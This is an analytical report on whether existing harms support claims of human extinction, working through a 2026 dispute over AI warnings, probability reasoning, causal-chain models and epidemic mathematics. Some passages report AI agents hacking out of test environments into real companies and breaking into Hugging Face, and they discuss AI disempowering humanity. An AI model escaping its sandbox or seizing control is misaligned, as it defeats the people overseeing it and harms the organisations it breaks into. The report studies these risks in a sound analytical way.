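# Can existing harms justify claims that a threat will cause human extinction?

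## What does a claim of human extinction assert?

Human extinction means that every living human dies and no later generation follows. For several decades, researchers have studied possible causes, including asteroid impacts, engineered diseases, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 a warning about AI set off a public dispute. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS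 News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

Coxon and Hubinger were both talking about AI systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger said he thinks the risk from present models is low (Hindustan Times, *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*). He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the sharpest human minds, which he thinks could arise through recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction" (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

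In a CNN article carried by Scripps News, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he meant everyone on the planet dying, "like the last human drawing the last breath". The critics' main complaint in the article was the lack of an explanation of how software would kill 8.3 billion people in a decade. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates. Soares thinks the details don't matter, because a self-improving AI would find methods beyond human imagination. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Coxon conceded on X that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey", and that the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade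 dismissed the arguments as science fiction. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI backed the warning, while a Pentagon official called it a doom loop.

### Extinction and its neighbours

Human extinction means that nobody is left, so its definition has no threshold to dispute. But one event need not kill everyone directly. A disease that made everyone infertile would cause extinction even if the last people died of old age. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's (2025) research review, *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they inhabit, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

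In this report, a global catastrophe is a disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity but leaves survivors. Writers disagree about the threshold. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population. With 8.3 billion people alive, 10% is 830 million deaths, or 83 times Bostrom and Ćirković's figure. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, enough to meet their threshold but not the Foundation's.

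Collapse is the breakdown of the systems that keep a large society running, such as law enforcement and the supply of food, water and power. Many deaths would probably follow, but the term doesn't imply any particular number. Disempowerment means that people lose control over their collective future, for instance to AI systems they can no longer overrule, and this could happen without anyone dying.

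An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects that some people may survive. Permanent disempowerment counts, and so does a collapse, but only if later generations never rebuild.

People in the September dispute moved between these outcomes, sometimes within a sentence. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, as writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and later referring to "extinction-level bad outcomes". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes are *similarly* bad. Marks may well have meant permanent disempowerment, which many people would rank close to extinction. But ranking two outcomes as equally bad does not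 turn evidence for one into evidence for the other, so showing that AI systems could seize control of governments does not show that anybody would die.

Coxon warned that everyone might be dead by the end of the decade. In a later interview with the Wall Street Journal, he said that by the end of next year "things could be out of control already", which is a claim about disempowerment rather than extinction. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"* turned his warning into one about a "mass extinction event", which biologists use to mean the loss of most species.

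A species can even "end" without a disaster. The philosopher Huw Price, quoted in TRT World's *Contemplating the impact*, described a future in which the purely biological human species is gone because everybody has access to technology that augments them. That would not require anyone to die. In the same article, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson said she could imagine someone finding a way to spread a poison like anthrax more quickly, but she called the result a horrible weapon, not an existential threat.

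Sceptics and scholars can also be imprecise about extinction. The CNN article that pressed Soares for a mechanism (the physical process by which a threat kills people) said, without giving one itself, that nuclear weapons are generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly. His review uses "existential" and "extinction" interchangeably, as he states at the start. As a result, it sets Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over the coming century beside other researchers' estimate for full human extinction. Ord's figure, from his book *The Precipice*, is for existential catastrophe, which can leave survivors.

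### The distance between most people and everyone

For a population of 8.3 billion, the arithmetic looks like this.

| Share killed | Deaths | People left alive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 830 million | 7.47 billion |
| 90% | 7.47 billion | 830 million |
| 99% | about 8.2 billion | 83 million |
| 99.99% | about 8.3 billion | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | about 8.3 billion | 8,300 |
| 100% | 8.3 billion | 0 |

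From the 99.99% row down, the death toll barely changes, but the futures are very different. A disaster that kills 90% of people cuts the population by a factor of ten, and it takes ten such cuts in a row to bring 8.3 billion below one. A disaster that kills 99.99% makes only four of those cuts, so by this measure it is less than halfway to extinction, even though almost everyone has died.

How hard the remaining six cuts would be depends on the causal chain, the sequence of steps from the first event to the last death. The 830,000 survivors might starve within a year, or they might have survived because the threat cannot reach them.

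Benthall gives a formula in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. The hazard is the dangerous event, exposure is whatever stands to be lost, and vulnerability is how badly the hazard damages what it reaches. He notes that the exposure in an extinction warning is as large as it could be, since it includes all human lives from some date onward. The table is about vulnerability. If vulnerability means the share of people the hazard kills, a global catastrophe requires a value of 0.1 and extinction requires 1. An event with a value of 0.9999 would be the worst in history, but it would not be extinction.

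### Two inferences from harm already done

People who warn of extinction often cite damage that has already happened. Marks followed his sentence about extinction with the example of AI agents that had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. Coxon described the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into during a security test, as a warning shot. In its simplest form, the argument from harm is that a threat will kill everyone because it already does harm. Neither Marks nor Coxon put it that simply. Coxon thinks that current models could not cause extinction, so his version also needs a premise about what later systems will be able to do, and it depends mostly on that premise.

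The opposite argument, from survivors, is that this threat will not kill everyone because similar harms left survivors. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) describes people who see the same break-ins as a faster version of a computer-security problem that defenders have spent decades learning to fight. One interviewee, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, called them security incidents but declined to predict the future, so he did not draw the sceptical conclusion. Xing came closer to it, saying that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available on the internet, yet the weapons remain rare because regulation and law enforcement already control the supplies.

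Both arguments rely on precedents, past events similar enough to the threat to count as evidence about it, but human extinction has no precedent. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never occurred. Someone arguing from harm therefore has to extrapolate from a small event to an enormous one, while someone arguing from survivors has to assume that whatever kept people alive in earlier events will also be present in the next one.

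The likelihood ratio gives a way to weigh either argument. It is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. The rule for using it is short:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone assigns a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99, to the claim that a certain threat will kill everyone. Then a harmful incident occurs. If the incident had a 60% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, it was three times as likely if the claim is true. The odds therefore triple to 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9%. If the incident had a 60% chance of happening either way, the probability stays at 1%, however frightening the incident was.

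The size of a harm is a poor guide to its value as evidence, which depends on whether people who reject the claim should have been surprised by the harm. Raising a probability from 1% to 10%, the minimum Hubinger named, would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 11. The ratios from several incidents multiply only to the extent that the incidents are independent evidence. Four break-ins through the same faulty test setup are closer to one observation than to four.

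The same calculation applies to sceptics. If a threat could kill everyone only after it had grown much stronger, its early incidents would leave survivors whether or not the extinction claim is true. Coxon and his critics should both expect attacks by current AI models to kill nobody, so such an attack gives neither side a reason to change its view.

Khlaaf's point about disproof applies most strongly here. If believers and sceptics predict the same events until extinction, nothing that happens before then can count for or against either view. Soares's appeal to methods beyond human imagination makes this problem worse because it removes the intermediate steps that could be checked. A believer can solve the problem by naming an observable event, well short of extinction, that should happen if the claim is true and probably would not happen otherwise.

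### Possible, probable or certain

Read literally, Coxon's most quoted sentence is a report that the people building AI think it could kill everyone. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants that Coxon can presumably testify to what his colleagues think. That testimony is good evidence about opinion inside the companies but much weaker evidence about what AI will do. How much weaker depends on what those opinions are based on.

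The belief is only that extinction is possible. Supporting it takes only one route to everyone's death that nothing known would block, and an existing harm can help by demonstrating a step along that route. To refute the belief, a critic would have to show that every route is blocked, which is why even a writer as cautious as ÓhÉigeartaigh can say that extinction cannot be ruled out.

Hubinger claimed more, since he named an outcome, a period and a number. Supporting a probability of extinction requires evidence of how often a route would lead there, as well as evidence that the route exists. Some probabilities of catastrophic events have solid support. Astronomers have worked out the trajectories of 95% of asteroids wider than a kilometre, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a chance, based on that work, of about 1 in 120,000 that one of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century. Hubinger presented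 his figure as his personal view, and it is hard to know whether anyone can reliably estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. His figure is also compatible with an almost 90% chance of survival.

The period matters as much as the number. Coxon's "end of the decade" means around 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Marcus accepts that AI already causes harm but denies that it will kill all humans by 2030. He is plainly dismissive of Hubinger's fears too, but the denial in his title is consistent with Hubinger's estimate.

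Soares and his coauthor made the strongest kind of claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The claim is conditional, so the overall chance of extinction by this route also depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence. If someone does, the claim allows for no survivors. Supporting it would take evidence that every step follows and that every means of escape or resistance fails, and a single lasting community of survivors would refute it. Soares made a weaker claim in the CNN interview, where he called extinction "the most likely outcome". In the same article, his former colleague Thomas Larsen said of the arrival of superintelligence, "It's going to happen", but added that deliberate steps could stop it.

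## What must be shown between a first harm and the last death?

Most of the causal chain behind an extinction claim comes after the harm that people point to. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the chain into three stages. They start from the fact that human extinction has no precedent, so whatever causes it will probably have some feature that no earlier event had. But events with new features happen all the time. Many of them hurt people, and the large majority pose essentially no risk of extinction, so novelty alone is weak evidence. They explain that so few of these events threaten extinction because humanity has three layers of defence, and an extinction would have to get through all of them.

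### Origin, scaling and endgame

At the origin stage, prevention fails and a disaster starts. People tend to repeat activities that help them and discourage activities that hurt them, so a harmful process must either need little human help or get around that tendency. At the scaling stage, the disaster becomes global because people fail to contain it. At the endgame stage, it kills the last survivors or leaves them unable to keep the species going. The probability of extinction from a given threat over a given period is then

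p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe at all, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global if it occurs, and e is the probability that humanity dies out if it becomes global.

Suppose c is 50%, g is 10% and e is 1%. Then p is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If the catastrophe now begins, c becomes 100% and p doubles to 1 in 1,000. If c had started at 1%, the catastrophe's arrival would have multiplied p by a hundred, but p would still be only 1 in 1,000. A harm that is evidence only about c cannot raise p above g × e. To justify a higher p, someone arguing from harm has to show that the harm is also evidence about g or e.

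An incident that people contained is evidence about two stages, because prevention failed and containment then worked. Someone arguing from the harm will tend to cite the failed prevention, while the containment will be cited by someone arguing from the fact that people survived.

In the formula, g and e are conditional on what came before, so the stages need not be independent. But the formula assumes that every extinction passes through the middle stage. A disease that sterilised everyone would fit only if "global" meant reaching most of humanity rather than killing a tenth of it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out how one defence can affect another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, so a measure that lowers g could raise e.

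### Other ways to divide the chain

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, break a disaster into components instead of stages. They look for a critical system that people need to survive, a mechanism that spreads its failure around the world, and the human failures that allow both. In their asteroid example, nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid, its impact raises dust that spreads around the world, and the dust blocks sunlight long enough to undermine the global food system. A regional crop failure affects the same critical system but falls far short of a global catastrophe because nothing spreads it.

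Dividing a threat into steps in this way makes precedents from otherwise different disasters useful. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all reduce sunlight and cause mass starvation. Harvests after a large eruption are therefore evidence about how reduced sunlight after a nuclear war would affect food supplies, but not about whether such a war will start.

But Avin and colleagues were studying threats to a large share of humanity. They mention that survivors might face greater danger afterwards, but their scheme has no equivalent of the endgame, so someone could fill in all three of its components and still have described only a global catastrophe.

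*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out a longer sequence of pathways and barriers for AI. In this sequence, a hazardous process involving AI has serious real-world effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, and a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows. Then preservation or recovery fails too, causing an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that each transition needs its own empirical or theoretical argument, so evidence for one step can't replace evidence about the next.

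The paper, a preprint dated October 8, 2026, is a conceptual analysis with no new data. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that its many equations contain no measured values, and they do not estimate the probability of extinction. The paper is best read as a checklist. They call the sequence illustrative because some stages can happen together or drop out. The sequence ends in existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, so a person arguing for extinction has to narrow it. For extinction, they require an additional mechanism to eliminate the survivors, even if an AI-driven process has devastated the world's institutions.

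They also warn about estimating e from the record. If better safeguards stop the milder catastrophes, those that still occur will be worse on average. The chance of extinction given a catastrophe could then rise while the overall risk falls.

### Which harms bear on the early stages?

Origin is the easiest stage to support with evidence, because every harm we observe has already started. Accident reports, near misses and records of how often a hazard occurs are all evidence about this stage. The July attack on Hugging Face is also evidence of this kind.

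Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort the origins of disasters by how many people are involved and what those people know. A small group can cause a disaster by accident, through malice, or by doing something new without foreseeing its dangers. A large population can cause one through war, by knowingly overusing a shared resource, or by failing to notice the damage it does. People widely used asbestos before realising that it caused health problems, and burned fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before discovering that this contributed to climate change. Both cases are good precedents for the claim that a whole society can harm itself without knowing, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that no risk of this kind has yet threatened extinction.

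Scaling is harder to establish, because it requires showing both how the damage grows and why the response fails. Some disasters, such as a large asteroid impact, would be global almost from the start. Others grow in one or two large jumps through a system that concentrates power, which is how a few people in a chain of command could set off a nuclear war. An epidemic grows in many small steps. Showing growth by small steps would take a measured rate of spread and a reason to expect it to continue, while showing a large jump would mean identifying the system that makes it possible. The response is more likely to fail if people can't cooperate, the damage stays hidden, or events move too fast for anyone to act.

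Most existing harms stay local, so few of them help show whether a harm could grow to kill everyone, and even one that seems to help may not. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite research by Johnson and others on abrupt stock-price movements driven by trading algorithms, which looked like damage cascading faster than people could respond. They also cite later work by Braun and others, who found that a single large order dominated most of these miniature crashes. Anyone who had used the crashes as precedents for a runaway automated failure would have been wrong about the mechanism behind most of them.

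Models can partly make up for the lack of cases. Sienicki and Sienicki cite work by Buldyrev and others in which failures cascade between networks that depend on each other, making the combined system more fragile than either network alone. But applying that result to real power grids and communications networks would require evidence about how they depend on each other and what protects them.

Even a harm that is already global may give no evidence about how the last people would die. ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses a review by Partha Dasgupta that documents how much human society depends on ecosystems. Damage to those ecosystems can be expected to cause substantial harm around the world, but the review outlines no direct path from that harm to extinction.

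### Reaching the last survivors

To cause extinction, a threat that kills people directly has to reach everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The threat could be everywhere, as with a deadly burst of gamma rays or enough toxin in the atmosphere. It could travel with people, as a lethal disease with a long incubation period might. Or a human group or machine intelligence could deliberately try to reach everyone. They dismiss the possibility that a threat would reach everyone by chance as too unlikely.

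A threat can also cause human extinction indirectly. It might ruin the environment so badly that people can't grow food, or reduce births below the number needed to replace each generation. It might also destroy some ability that a society needs in the long run. Extinction by that route could take hundreds or thousands of years.

The evidence that would help depends on how the first harm leads to extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two examples involving nuclear war. In the first, a false alarm starts the war, smoke blocks the sun, and everyone starves. Supporting this story requires evidence about smoke, crops and stored food. In the second, a conventional war turns nuclear and some people survive, but their descendants never rebuild. Much later, another disaster kills them, one that an advanced society could easily have avoided. Crop models are little help with this story because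 it depends on whether societies recover.

Some people are much harder to reach than others. Some communities go months without outside contact, and some people have several years' worth of stored food. Nick Beckstead, whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote, listed people in disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples as populations that a contagious threat would have to reach. He argued that new shelters would add only a little protection because these refuges already exist. Karim Jebari, by contrast, proposed permanently staffed, self-sufficient underground refuges.

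Refuges differ in what they protect against. Isolation helps people avoid disease, but it doesn't help them through a failed harvest unless they have food. A submarine crew may outlast an epidemic, but it eventually has to come ashore and find a way to live. Someone hunting survivors, unlike a virus or dust cloud, can anticipate their plans. The harm done by past epidemics and famines and the fact that people survived them are therefore equally weak evidence about whether a deliberate attacker could succeed.

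The survivors may also face a second disaster while their defences are weakened. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra planes to the one where they collided, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two global catastrophes in quick succession might similarly cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone.

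### How many people would be enough?

Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* is the most detailed attempt to estimate e for a collapse. She defines collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems failing together for more than six months. She considers three levels of initial population loss, starting from about 8 billion people.

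If half of humanity died and the infrastructure and climate were unharmed, she thinks extinction within about a generation would be exceedingly unlikely. With 90% dead, severe damage and a nuclear winter, she thinks it would be very unlikely. With 99.99% dead, which leaves 800,000 people, she still thinks it fairly unlikely, though she is less sure. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000, without counting the effects of a damaged climate or infrastructure.

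Rodriguez's optimism depends partly on what she calls the grace period. In her mildest case, food in shops and warehouses keeps survivors alive for between a year and a decade while they learn to farm, hunt or fish. She also estimates that there are between 1 and 2 billion subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could still farm, at least 50 million people would already know how to feed themselves.

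Some evidence does suggest that the last survivors of a catastrophe could die out. The Franklin expedition, with more than 100 men, became stranded in the Arctic and slowly died because it couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Expeditions in Australia and Florida died out in much less harsh environments. These are among the few existing harms that bear on this final stage of extinction, since in each case a fit and well-supplied group died out. But other people were living in the same region each time.

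Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the number needed to keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Falling below that range would not guarantee extinction. She cites the roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people living 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew quickly. But this example is about genetics. Those 350 people lived among much larger populations, while the last 350 people on Earth would have nobody to trade with or to take them in after a bad harvest.

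To show how hard it is to eliminate scattered groups, Rodriguez imagines 8 million survivors split into groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is 0.99 raised to the number of groups, so it depends only on how many groups there are. The table shows her group sizes alongside a version in which every group has 1,000 people.

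| Number of groups | Group size with 8 million survivors | Total survivors with 1,000 per group | Chance that every group dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 8 million | effectively zero |
| 800 | 10,000 | 800,000 | about 1 in 3,100 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 8,000 | 92% |

If survivors are in groups of 1,000, extinction becomes more likely than not when fewer than about 69,000 people survive. That number falls within Rodriguez's range, but her range is a best guess, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

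The result depends far more on the groups' fates being independent than on the 99%. If the row with 800 groups also included a 10% chance that one cause, such as ten years without harvests anywhere, killed every group, the chance of extinction would rise from 1 in 3,100 to about 1 in 10. Rodriguez says her calculations underestimate the risk if the groups' fates are linked. She thinks the links would usually be weak, because it is very hard to come up with a disaster that damages every region equally and because a drought in one place does not affect other places. Her argument is persuasive for wars and asteroids, but much less so for an enemy that looks for survivors, because that enemy could link the fates of all the groups by itself.

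Rodriguez presents the work as a first step, and one section draws on popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and interviews with experts. She also leaves the possibility of a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation out of her analysis. Her work is a good reason to doubt that collapse leads quickly to extinction, but it does not rule out slower routes.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

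Anyone estimating the probability of a chain of events can get almost any answer by choosing how to divide it into steps. If extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the total probability is about 3%. But if a single unknown fact decides whether all five steps happen or none do, the total is 50%, even though each step still has a 50% chance.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attacker is highly competent. A competent attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the five steps, and an incompetent one has a 10% chance. Beforehand, each step still has a 50% chance of success, but the chance of completing all five is about 30%. Completing the first step is evidence of competence, so it raises the chance of completing the second to 82%. If the attacker keeps succeeding, the chance of completing each later step is close to 90%.

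Ignoring this is called the multiple stage fallacy. An online explanation titled *Multiple stage fallacy* uses an example from the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 described six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

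Silver should have estimated the later stages for a candidate strong enough to have passed the earlier ones. He also treated the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, as necessary, but Trump avoided it by winning enough delegates. People tend to give middling probabilities, so adding stages lowers the combined estimate even when nobody intends it to. If ten stages each have a true probability of 90%, the combined probability is 35%, but guessing 80% for each gives 11%.

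Multiplying conditional probabilities is a valid rule, and critics can't check a claim that nobody has broken into parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, therefore goes too far when he concludes that nobody should reason this way at all. A better response is to ask whether extinction could happen without each step. Extinction requires origin, scaling and endgame, because they describe how far a disaster has gone, whatever its cause, but it doesn't require many of the barriers in Sienicki and Sienicki's paper. Human misuse, for instance, can begin with an AI system that does exactly what its user asks, so a failure of technical alignment is not a necessary step.

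The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which makes extinction look too likely. If twenty independent routes to extinction each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. People dislike giving extreme numbers, and here that pushes the total up. If the true figure for each route is 0.2%, which may feel too small to write down, the total is only about 4%.

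The routes may also share a barrier. Suppose all twenty require the same safeguard to fail, which has a 5% chance, and each route then has a 20% chance of succeeding. Each route alone still has a 1% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now just under 5%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 5%. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications or institutions, so we learn little by counting them.

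The barrier that routes to extinction most often share is the final step of killing the scattered survivors. Twenty different ways to start a global catastrophe may all leave that step to be completed. Its difficulty varies by route, since a remote island might protect its people from a disease but not from a decade of failed harvests. Each route therefore needs its own estimate of e, which a longer list of ways to start a disaster does not provide.

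## Why have the worst epidemics left survivors?

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) notes that infectious disease has caused the greatest death tolls in human history. Epidemics therefore provide more evidence than any other threat for both the argument from harm and the argument from survivors.

Death tolls for past epidemics are rough estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the Black Death killed more than 25% of Europe's population, while Toby Ord gives 25% to 50% for the regions struck by the great bubonic plagues. A common estimate for the 1918 influenza is more than 50 million deaths, but the range of 1% to 5% of humanity equals 18 million to 90 million. For COVID-19, the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, which is about 0.2% of humanity and nearly three times the number that governments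 had reported.

The epidemics in the Americas after 1492 were deadlier than any of these, and their deaths are the hardest to count. Estimates of the population before Europeans arrived range from under 10 million to over 100 million, so the total death toll is uncertain. For some peoples, Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite losses of 86% (the Massachusett), 95% (the Quiripi-Unquachog) and 98% (the Western Abenaki). Several diseases arrived together among people with no immunity to them, and war and displacement added to the deaths.

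These losses are the strongest historical precedent for a disease killing nearly everyone in a population. Even so, if a disease killed 98% of people worldwide today, 166 million would survive. Reducing 8.3 billion people to none would take ten successive tenfold cuts, and a 98% loss is equivalent to fewer than two of them.

### What Thorstad and Ord conclude from past pandemics

Ord estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 1 in 30 chance that engineered ones will. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* that Ord gives too little support for either number.

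Ord and Thorstad agree about the history. Ord reviews the plague of Justinian, the Black Death, the epidemics in the Americas and the 1918 influenza, and concludes that civilisation in the affected areas faltered but recovered. He thinks civilisation would probably also survive similar death rates worldwide. Thorstad quotes that passage because he draws the same lesson. He also accepts Ord's argument that humans and similar species have lasted too long for natural extinction risks to exceed 0.1% a century.

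Ord and Thorstad disagree about the remaining risk. Ord says that people now live closer together and travel more, but also have much better medicine, and that it is hard to know which change matters more. He thinks a natural pandemic is unlikely to cause extinction, so most of his 1 in 10,000 estimate comes from the possibility that civilisation collapses and never recovers. Thorstad replies, and seems right, that this only identifies what Ord needs to argue for. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord means his figures to show the right order of magnitude, but an order-of-magnitude estimate still needs some basis.

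Thorstad's own use of COVID-19 is weaker. He says nobody believes that running the pandemic 10,000 times would produce even one existential catastrophe. A reader replied that he should instead imagine 10,000 natural pandemics of different kinds, some of which might kill more than half of the people they infect. COVID-19 was never going to be that deadly, so we can learn almost nothing about such pandemics by rerunning it. But the reader admitted not knowing how many of the 10,000 would be that deadly, or what would happen next if they were. Working out what would happen next requires some explanation of why epidemics stop.

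### Why an epidemic stops before it reaches everyone

Epidemiologists write R0 for the number of people that each case infects, on average, when everyone is susceptible. If R0 is 3, the first case infects three people. As the epidemic goes on, more of the contacts that could pass on the disease involve people who have already had it, and those contacts are wasted. Once two-thirds of the population has caught it, the average case infects only one other person and the number of new cases starts to fall. But many people are still infectious at that point, so the epidemic continues well past its peak. The final-size equation gives the share of people, s, who never catch the disease:

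s = exp(−R0(1 − s))

By the end of an epidemic, a share 1 − s of the population has had the disease, and each of those people has had, on average, R0 contacts that could pass it on. That makes R0(1 − s) contacts per member of the population. If they fall at random, the chance that a given person receives none is exp(−R0(1 − s)). Those who receive none escape infection, so their share of the population is s = exp(−R0(1 − s)).

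| R0 | Share who escape infection | Number of people, out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42% | 3.5 billion |
| 3 | 6% | about 490 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 58 million |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 380,000 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | about 2,500 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 17 |

Textbooks usually list the R0 of measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, as 12 to 18. A disease with an R0 of 15 that killed everyone who caught it would leave 2,500 survivors scattered across the world, roughly one for every 3 million dead. That is fewer than the 8,000 to 80,000 survivors at which Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not.

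Most diseases don't kill everyone who catches them. With an R0 of 15 and a fatality rate of 99%, about 83 million people would catch the disease and live. For fewer than 80,000 people to survive in total, the disease would have to kill more than 99.999% of those it infected. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give rabies and septicaemic plague as diseases that kill nearly 100% of untreated patients. An extinction claim depends heavily on how close the fatality rate is to 100%.

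The equation also assumes that everyone is equally susceptible, that people mix at random, and that nobody changes their behaviour. When susceptibility varies, the most susceptible people tend to catch the disease early. Those who remain are harder to infect, so the epidemic stops sooner than the equation predicts. The 1918 influenza killed about 6% of young adults but spared the elderly in many places, most likely because a similar virus had given them some immunity in childhood. The peoples of the Americas had no such immunity.

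People in remote villages meet their neighbours more often than travellers from distant cities, so populations do not mix perfectly. This isolation saves some people, though less reliably than one might hope. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that the 1918 influenza spread to virtually every human community, and that chickenpox can infect more than 95% of a population. Most communities survived the 1918 influenza because most people who caught it recovered, so their survival is poor evidence about how well isolation would protect them from a deadlier disease.

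People also act to slow epidemics. Thorstad cites an estimate that restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei may have cut the number of COVID-19 cases there by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. A good response depends on knowing how dangerous the disease is, which can take time. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, one early estimate of the fatality rate was between 0.0004% and 0.06%, and another was between 0.2% and 1.2%. A disease that killed half the people it infected would be much harder to underestimate, and people would probably do more to avoid it.

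### What happens when the dead no longer take up contacts?

Immune survivors protect other people by taking up contacts that might otherwise spread the disease, which the dead can't do. If a disease kills everyone who catches it, the final-size equation holds only if the living meet fewer people as the population shrinks. Biologists call this density-dependent transmission. It creates a threshold below which the disease can't sustain itself. With an R0 of 3, each case infects fewer than one other person once the density of living people falls below a third of its starting level, so the disease dies out before its hosts do.

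Suppose instead that each person keeps meeting the same number of people each day, however many have died. All of those meetings are with living people, many of whom are still susceptible. In the simplest model of this kind, a disease that kills everyone it infects wipes out the whole population whenever R0 is above 1. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) call it well known that an epidemic can drive its hosts extinct if their contact rate stays constant.

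*Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* reports that blood tests for a range of human diseases are roughly consistent with an R0 that is the same in small and large populations. That is closer to the model with constant contact, so a density threshold is not a reliable argument against extinction. But a town that has always been small is different from a city that has lost 99% of its residents. The few people left in the city might gather for food and safety, or keep away from each other. They would also have to travel for the disease to reach the next city, and a model with a single well-mixed population leaves out that step.

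### Does evolution make diseases milder?

A virus that kills people quickly may have less time to spread, so natural selection can favour milder strains. In September 2026, the cancer doctor Vinay Prasad used this idea to dispute the claim that AI could kill everyone with a virus. He is confident that AI could help make a virus deadlier or more transmissible. To kill everyone, he argued, the virus would need to be both and avoid being displaced by mutants that spread better but kill less often. His example was the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and he noted that COVID-19 had left more than 99% of people alive. He also said he could be wrong.

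His example shows that a milder strain can replace a more severe one, but not that this will happen in time to prevent most of the deaths. Omicron appeared almost two years into the pandemic, and nearly all of those 14.9 million excess deaths came before it took over. Delta, the dominant variant before Omicron, spread more easily than the strains it replaced and was more severe in most studies. By the time Omicron arrived, many people also had some immunity from vaccines or earlier infections, which made it look milder than it would have in 2020.

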